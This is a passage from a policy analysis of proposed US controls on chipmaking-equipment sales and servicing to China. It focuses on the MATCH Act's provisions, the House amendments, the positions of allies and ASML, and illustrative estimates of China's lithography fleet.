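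McGuire and the committee would also restrict every tool that can process 300mm wafers. Fabs make all advanced chips on these wafers, which are the largest they use. A wafer's diameter is easy to check, and a toolmaker cannot avoid the rule by making a machine slightly slower or less accurate. But most fabs that make chips at 90nm and below also use 300mm wafers, so the rule would cover the NXT:1965i along with equipment for making car and appliance chips. It would not cover some tools in 3B993, so the committee wants both lists.

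The 300mm rule might be narrower in practice than it sounds, because the committee would let officials approve a license if a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantities. Ordinary etching machines might qualify, since the Bureau found Chinese equivalents as early as 2015. In their letter, the lawmakers propose a similar test, asking for countrywide controls on equipment and parts that China cannot produce itself. McGuire is stricter and recommends a policy of denial.

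### Older chips are a separate aim

McGuire also wants the 300mm rule to limit China's share of the market for older chips, which he defines as those at 28nm and above. This goal has little to do with the lead in advanced chips. China made 34% of older chips in 2023, and he cites a projection that it will make 47% by 2027 and overtake Taiwan as the largest producer. The United States makes 4%. Nearly 60% of the older-chip fabs that started production between 2023 and 2025 were in China.

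McGuire fears that China could disrupt the world's supply of simple chips, as it can with other goods it dominates. That concern is reasonable, but Sullivan's goal was a lead in advanced chips, and a country could keep an enormous lead in those while depending on China for simple ones.

The two aims partly overlap, because weapons also use older chips. For this reason, the House Select Committee wants to put Chinese companies that make logic chips at 45nm or below on the Entity List. But if Washington cares only about advanced chips, stopping the 56 ordinary tools in the example is an unwanted side effect of stopping the other 14. If it also wants to slow China's production of older chips, stopping the 56 is part of the purpose.

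### The machines China already has

China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. Its share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

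IO+ estimates that China's fleet has more than 300 machines. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, estimates about 350, worth over $25 billion. If the higher estimate is right, China bought about a quarter of its fleet in 2024.

This stockpile weakens the case for restricting only immersion machines. The machines bought in 2024 alone could in theory print about 20 times as many wafers as Huawei's target for 2026 requires, even with poor yields. If existing machines keep working and fabs can spare them from other products, stopping new sales would take years to limit AI chip output. A fab that wants to expand may run short of etching, deposition or measuring tools first. If so, restricting everything in 3B993 and 3B994 would reduce output sooner, though Chinese toolmakers are better at replacing some of those tools than immersion machines.

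Proposals to stop sales often come with proposals to stop repairs because of the size of China's existing fleet. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site. It warns that unless this work is limited, China's fleet could run indefinitely.

### Lost sales and research

The 300mm rule would put most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue at risk. In 2024 the three American companies sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion.

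A ban on immersion machines would cost much less, and ASML would bear most of the loss. The American Enterprise Institute values the machines China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. IO+ reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion, but that is nearly all of ASML's expected sales in China this year, including dry lithography machines and maintenance. American toolmakers would lose orders only from Chinese fabs that cancelled expansions because they could not get lithography machines.

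Other customers might make up part of the loss. The House Select Committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China could not expand, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" and the outlook for 2030 would barely change. Rick Wallace, who runs KLA, also said customers would move their investment. Executives have an interest in reassuring investors, but these statements weaken the industry's warnings about losing sales in China.

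ASML's recent sales give some support to Wennink's view. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*). ASML expects about 20% in 2026, or €9 billion, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. That implies total sales of about €45 billion in 2026, compared with roughly €28 billion in 2024. ASML would therefore grow by more than half over those two years while its Chinese sales fell slightly. But an AI boom is under way, and ASML still has €9 billion in Chinese sales to lose.

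The effect on research is harder to judge. As an invented example, suppose a toolmaker has $10 billion in annual revenue, gets 40% of it from China and spends 15% of it on research. A complete ban on sales to China would cost it $4 billion a year. If customers elsewhere replaced half of that, its revenue would fall to $8 billion and its research budget would fall from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The company could protect the budget by accepting lower profits, or governments could pay the difference. The committee suggests that the United States, Europe and Japan invest together in the equipment industry, but it does not estimate the cost.

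This matters more if the goal is the largest possible lead rather than a relative one. If a toolmaker develops its next machine a year late, every fab outside China that was waiting for it is delayed too, which offsets some of the gain from slowing China.

### Retaliation

The American Enterprise Institute accepts that China would probably retaliate against its proposals and expects serious friction with the Netherlands. The Dutch government has already objected to American claims over ASML's sales, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

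IO+ reports that Beijing could further restrict exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to choose between violating an American rule and violating a Chinese one.

A narrower ban that the United States can keep in place may deny China more equipment than a wide one it has to abandon. Washington suspended the affiliates rule after China restricted rare earths, and a 300mm rule would probably hurt China more and give it a stronger reason to respond. If Washington then suspended the 300mm rule too, Chinese fabs could stockpile tools before it came back.

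### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales of immersion machines to China. In October 2026, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) adds that Dassen said the technology was 11 years old and thought the bill could lead to faster illegal copying. ASML has billions of euros at stake, so its prediction is hardly neutral, but it also knows the market very well.

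The usual reply is that Beijing is already trying as hard as it can to build its own chipmaking machines. The House Select Committee points to a Chinese plan from 2015, years before the broad American controls, that aimed for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion since 2014. The committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could make good use of much more money.

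That reply addresses only part of ASML's argument. Beijing can pay companies to develop a machine, but those companies also need fabs willing to use it. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". She said the choice for Chinese customers may be "this or nothing".

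The committee argues that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers most, because the toolmakers can replace one foreign tool at a time while learning from busy fabs that still have good foreign equipment for everything else. A wide ban, it says, would force China to replace every tool at once, with fewer new fabs in which to test the replacements. This argument is plausible, but it counts against banning immersion machines alone, since that would be the kind of narrow control the committee warns about. It also depends on allies joining the ban.

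@lithos_graphein wants to keep selling China some immersion machines so that Chinese companies cannot gain a foothold. He says Nikon cannot get its immersion machines into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's. He also fears that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, local engineers would be free to take 350 of them apart and collect the data they produce.

Nikon's experience is good evidence that a capable machine can fail against an established supplier. But Nikon's customers can usually count on ASML to keep supplying them. Van der Lugt thinks Chinese fabs have already stopped trusting that Dutch technology will be available in the long run, so the threat of a ban may be pushing them toward Chinese machines even while sales continue.

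### How good are China's own machines?

In July 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, which fabs would now test for 28nm production. This progress puts China only about a year behind its 2015 plan.

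The term "mass production" overstates China's plans. According to Sterling, China plans to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. SMIC has been testing another Chinese immersion machine since September 2025 and hopes to start using it in production from 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that this machine has been compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008. Even a good Chinese machine would need foreign supplies. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemical used in immersion lithography.

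EUV is further away. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* says China is about where ASML was 16 years before TSMC used EUV for its 5nm chips. China could move faster than ASML did, since it knows the technology works.

Forecasts for immersion machines differ widely. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, told Zhang that China's lithography industry would become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. @lithos_graphein thinks China still won't be able to make the better immersion models by 2030.

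An example shows why the dispute over Chinese toolmaking matters. Suppose that without a ban, China buys 60 foreign immersion machines a year from 2027. Suppose also that Chinese companies make 20 machines in 2027, as planned, and that a ban leads them to raise output by 20 machines every year after that. Only the planned output for 2027 is a real figure, and the other numbers are invented.

| What happens from 2027 to 2031 | Foreign machines | Chinese machines | Total |
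|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, and Chinese output grows just as quickly | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| No ban, and foreign sales hold Chinese output at 20 a year | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Ban | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the House Select Committee is right that China would build its industry anyway, the ban would halve the number of machines China adds. If ASML is right that the ban would speed up Chinese production, China would still have 100 fewer machines at the end of 2031 than without the ban. But Chinese companies would then make 120 machines in 2032 and 140 in 2033, compared with the 80 a year China would have added without the ban. The totals would be equal at the end of 2033, and after that the ban would leave China with more machines.

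The example treats every machine as equally good, which favours China because early Chinese machines will probably be slower and less reliable than ASML's. The result also depends on when the lead matters most. An official who expects the next five years of AI development to be decisive could support the ban even if they agree with ASML about how it would affect Chinese toolmakers.

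## What would the MATCH Act require, and does it choose between the two?

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would combine countrywide and fab-specific limits by restricting some tools for all of China and cutting off a long list of Chinese companies from every kind of equipment. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt both. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the bill on April 2, 2026, and Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads it in the House. According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026), its purpose is to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves.

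### Which tools would it keep from all of China?

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives officials 60 days to list "covered" equipment. A machine or component belongs on the list if, on the day the bill becomes law, no country of concern makes a product in high volume that is comparable to what the global market leader sells. China is the main country of concern, and the others are Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

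Under this test, many ordinary etching machines might stay off the list because Chinese companies make similar ones. Immersion lithography machines would be on it, since China plans to make only five in 2026. The reference date makes the test stricter, because a foreign machine would stay on the list even if Chinese companies began mass-producing a comparable one a year after the bill passed. Estevez more recently took the view that a control is no longer needed once such mass production begins.

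Officials would have to list certain tools whatever they thought of China's abilities: all immersion DUV machines, equipment for depositing cobalt, machines that etch at very low temperatures, and tools that make the vertical connections in stacked chips. The bill covers these tools regardless of performance, so the list would include ASML's NXT:1965i, which 3B993 does not cover. The list would also include everything that already needs a license for a whole country of concern. Officials would presume that the tools in 3B993 belong on the list, though they could remove individual tools. The bill would therefore undo much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 decision to restrict those tools only for certain fabs.

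For covered equipment, officials would follow a policy of denial for every Chinese-owned fab, including the older fabs that current rules treat more leniently.

The countrywide limits exempt any fab that exists when the bill becomes law, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it. The existing plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China would qualify, but new ones would not. A fab would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it, but the buyer would still get the machines inside, so this only partly addresses the problem of takeovers like SMIC's of Motorola's fab in Tianjin.

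The exemption does not guarantee these companies any equipment, because they would still need their annual American licenses. It also does not settle the argument over SK Hynix's empty cleanroom in Dalian, because it depends on whether a fab already exists and does not distinguish between maintaining a fab and expanding it.

### Which fabs would lose everything?

The fab-specific part of the bill applies to any item the United States can bring under its jurisdiction, including spare parts. It covers every facility in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, with the same exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs. It also covers facilities linked to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, whatever those facilities produce.

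A facility can be covered if one of these companies owns it, used to own it, or directs its production. Even a joint research agreement can be enough. This test would probably have covered SwaySure and Pengxinxu two years before they were added to the Entity List, because they shared an owner with a chipmaker linked to Huawei.

The wording is so broad that it would also cover fabs that nobody worries about. A company that makes simple car chips could lose its suppliers because it had a research agreement with Huawei. The sponsors cannot have meant to include TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, but parts of the bill do if read literally, because the clause has no limit on location and TSMC used to make chips for Huawei.

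The table shows how the original bill would treat three fabs in China, assuming the last two have no link to the named companies.

| Sale or service | SMIC's older fab | Unconnected Chinese fab making older chips | Existing Samsung fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion machine | Refused | Refused | Current rules |
| Ordinary etching machine | Refused | No license, if officials have not listed the machine | Current rules |
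| Repair of an immersion machine | Refused | Refused | Current rules |

The MATCH Act would extend limits on both named companies and the country as a whole, although FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as replacing a broken system of entity-based restrictions with countrywide prohibitions. Congress would settle the treatment of named companies by law, so the Bureau could no longer list a company like SMIC and then approve most applications to supply it.

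### How would the bill bring allies along?

American officials would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. Within 150 days, they would either certify that every allied country making covered equipment had adopted matching controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. Allies could use controls that differ from American law but have "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could comply without creating its own Entity List.

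The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, it would have to tell Congress that the delay served national security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling, and that an ally was already taking verifiable steps.

If an ally still had not acted, the United States would have to apply its own controls to that country's exports. It could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain any controlled American parts, depend on American technology, or include chips made with American equipment. The December 2024 rules already use similar claims but exempt most exports from Japan and the Netherlands. Washington can already end that exemption, but the bill would require it to do so for a country that had not acted.

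The United States can also pressure allies by restricting American components. If an American factory supplies the light source for a Dutch lithography machine, Washington can forbid using that part in machines for China. Officials could lift these measures once the ally adopted matching controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

The MATCH Act would expire after five years. The Bureau could probably keep the restrictions after that, since it wrote the current rules without the act, but it would no longer have to.

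### How did the House soften it?

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee started from a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a similar version to the annual defence bill through the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | As introduced | June amendment |
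|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to sell equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | License, always refused | License |
| Tools that officials must list | Everything already controlled countrywide, all immersion machines and several other types; 3B993 by presumption | 3B001, 3B002 and all immersion machines |
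| Companies covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if US controls already restricted them |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt from countrywide limits | The same |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The longer deadline gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile. At its 2024 rate, China could buy 37 immersion machines in 150 days and 59 in 240 days.

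The June amendment keeps immersion machines on the countrywide list but drops the presumption that the rest of 3B993 belongs there. Officials could still add the other tools if they found that China made nothing comparable in high volume. They would reassess this each year instead of using the original bill's fixed reference date, so a tool could come off the list as Chinese toolmakers improved. Immersion machines would stay on the list even if China learned to make good ones.

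The original bill would have cut off a Hua Hong fab's suppliers whatever the fab made. The June version leaves out Huawei and Hua Hong, so officials would first have to establish that the fab was making advanced chips. They have had difficulty with this before, and were slow to act on Huali's Fab 6.

### What would happen to machines already in China?

The limits on servicing could matter more than the limits on sales in the first few years, because China already has many immersion machines. Both versions define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. Dutch and Japanese companies still do this work at China's advanced fabs. The original bill would require officials to refuse all servicing at fabs linked to the named companies, and servicing of covered tools at every other Chinese-owned fab.

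Suppose Chinese fabs have 300 immersion machines and would buy 60 more each year if they could. Suppose also that a machine loses a fifth of its remaining output each year if its maker stops maintaining it. Of these numbers, only the 300 is close to a real figure.

| Policy | Output after three years, measured in fully working machines |
|---|---|
| No new limits | 480 |
| Ban on sales | 300 |
| Ban on sales, and no servicing at fabs that own a third of the machines | 251 |
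| Ban on sales, and no servicing anywhere | 154 |

Officials could produce something like the 251 result under the June version by refusing licenses for advanced fabs and granting them elsewhere. The estimates depend heavily on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines. If they kept the annual loss to 5%, a complete servicing ban would leave the equivalent of 257 machines instead of 154.

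The version negotiated for the defence bill would also require a license for servicing instead of banning it. That requirement could still be strict. The June text sets a presumption of denial for equipment but, in most passages, no review policy for servicing. One passage requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This might mean the same standard as for equipment, or only that American and allied officials should treat applications alike.

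### Why do allies object?

Dutch officials object mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. The foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules, and Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), the prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they can to get the bill scrapped. Sjoerdsma planned to hold talks in Washington on December 9 and 10. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another.

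The act would also affect Japanese toolmakers, and IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The June amendment would restrict Tokyo Electron less than ASML, because it drops the presumption that 3B993's etching, deposition and cleaning tools belong on the countrywide list. Tokyo Electron would still lose business from SMIC and the other companies that the amendment covers.

The sponsors reply that leaving alignment to allies has failed. In the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Ricketts criticizes a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing gets around with front companies, and says the current system "puts American companies last". The growth in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies supports part of this. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* in favour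 of the bill goes too far in claiming that Dutch and Japanese companies face no matching restrictions, since both governments already control immersion lithography. The larger gaps in their controls are in servicing and in sales of less advanced tools to advanced fabs.

Those gaps remain more than three years after the January 2023 agreement, which is a good reason to doubt that more talks alone would close them. Applying American jurisdiction might close them. Foreign toolmakers would find it very difficult to escape that jurisdiction by designing out American parts, because they would also need chips made without any American machines. The threat is therefore credible, which may be why the Dutch government is trying so hard to stop the bill.

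### Has it passed?

The MATCH Act was not yet law on December 9, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, and only two of the 22 measures it considered that day drew more opposition, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same session the committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill ordering the State Department to report on how effective the chip controls on China have been, so it approved the MATCH Act before seeing that report. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, claimed in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), also published by the committee, that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". His claim overlooks the machines Chinese fabs already have.

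By July, supporters were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and another bill on AI chips. The defence bill is attractive for this purpose because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, as Faisal points out. On December 3, Tim Scott approved all three measures, the first time he had signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

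Within days, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego cast doubt on the plan, saying the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes first and might slip to 2027. He did not object to the bill's aim, and he expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

The new text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on December 8. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes the bill's limits on chip exports to China but does not mention chipmaking equipment. The report is a few sentences long, so this is only weak evidence that negotiators left the MATCH Act out. If the Act does not pass before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, its sponsors will have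 to reintroduce it.

### Small yard or largest possible lead?

The bill's main test for tools is whether China makes a comparable product. This fits the small-yard approach and is close to the National Academies' 1982 condition that the only source be the United States or a friendly country with secure controls. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs also narrows the controls. The June amendment narrows them further, since immersion lithography is the only type of tool it would definitely add to the countrywide list. But the amendment also lowers the "high fence" by allowing exceptions for equipment and leaving room to approve repairs.

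The treatment of Chinese companies fits the goal of the largest possible lead more closely than "small yard, high fence." Both versions would cut off every Chinese toolmaker, including those that make only ordinary machines, which makes sense if the aim is to slow China's whole effort to replace foreign equipment. Both would also deny SMIC's older fabs every kind of equipment.

The servicing limits fit the same goal. SMIC was already about three generations behind TSMC at the end of 2025, so a government content with a two-generation lead would have little reason to stop SMIC's existing machines from running. The bill also lacks a sliding scale, which would loosen the controls as the technological frontier advances.

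The bill also aims to protect American toolmakers from foreign competitors, which is not a goal of either idea. The April and June versions state that nothing in them directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. If Washington failed to win over an ally or to enforce its own claims, American companies could cite that clause to oppose stricter limits on themselves. Even then, a government that put the largest possible lead first would withhold any tool that only American companies make.

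The defence bill published on December 8 takes a different approach to chips. According to RIA Novosti, it would bar all licenses for the most advanced chips but cap shipments of certain others to China at half the volume delivered to customers in the United States. The cap on quantity would be a sliding scale, rising as American purchases grew. If Congress added the MATCH Act, the same law would let China buy more chips as the American market expanded but would be intended to stop China from making its own.
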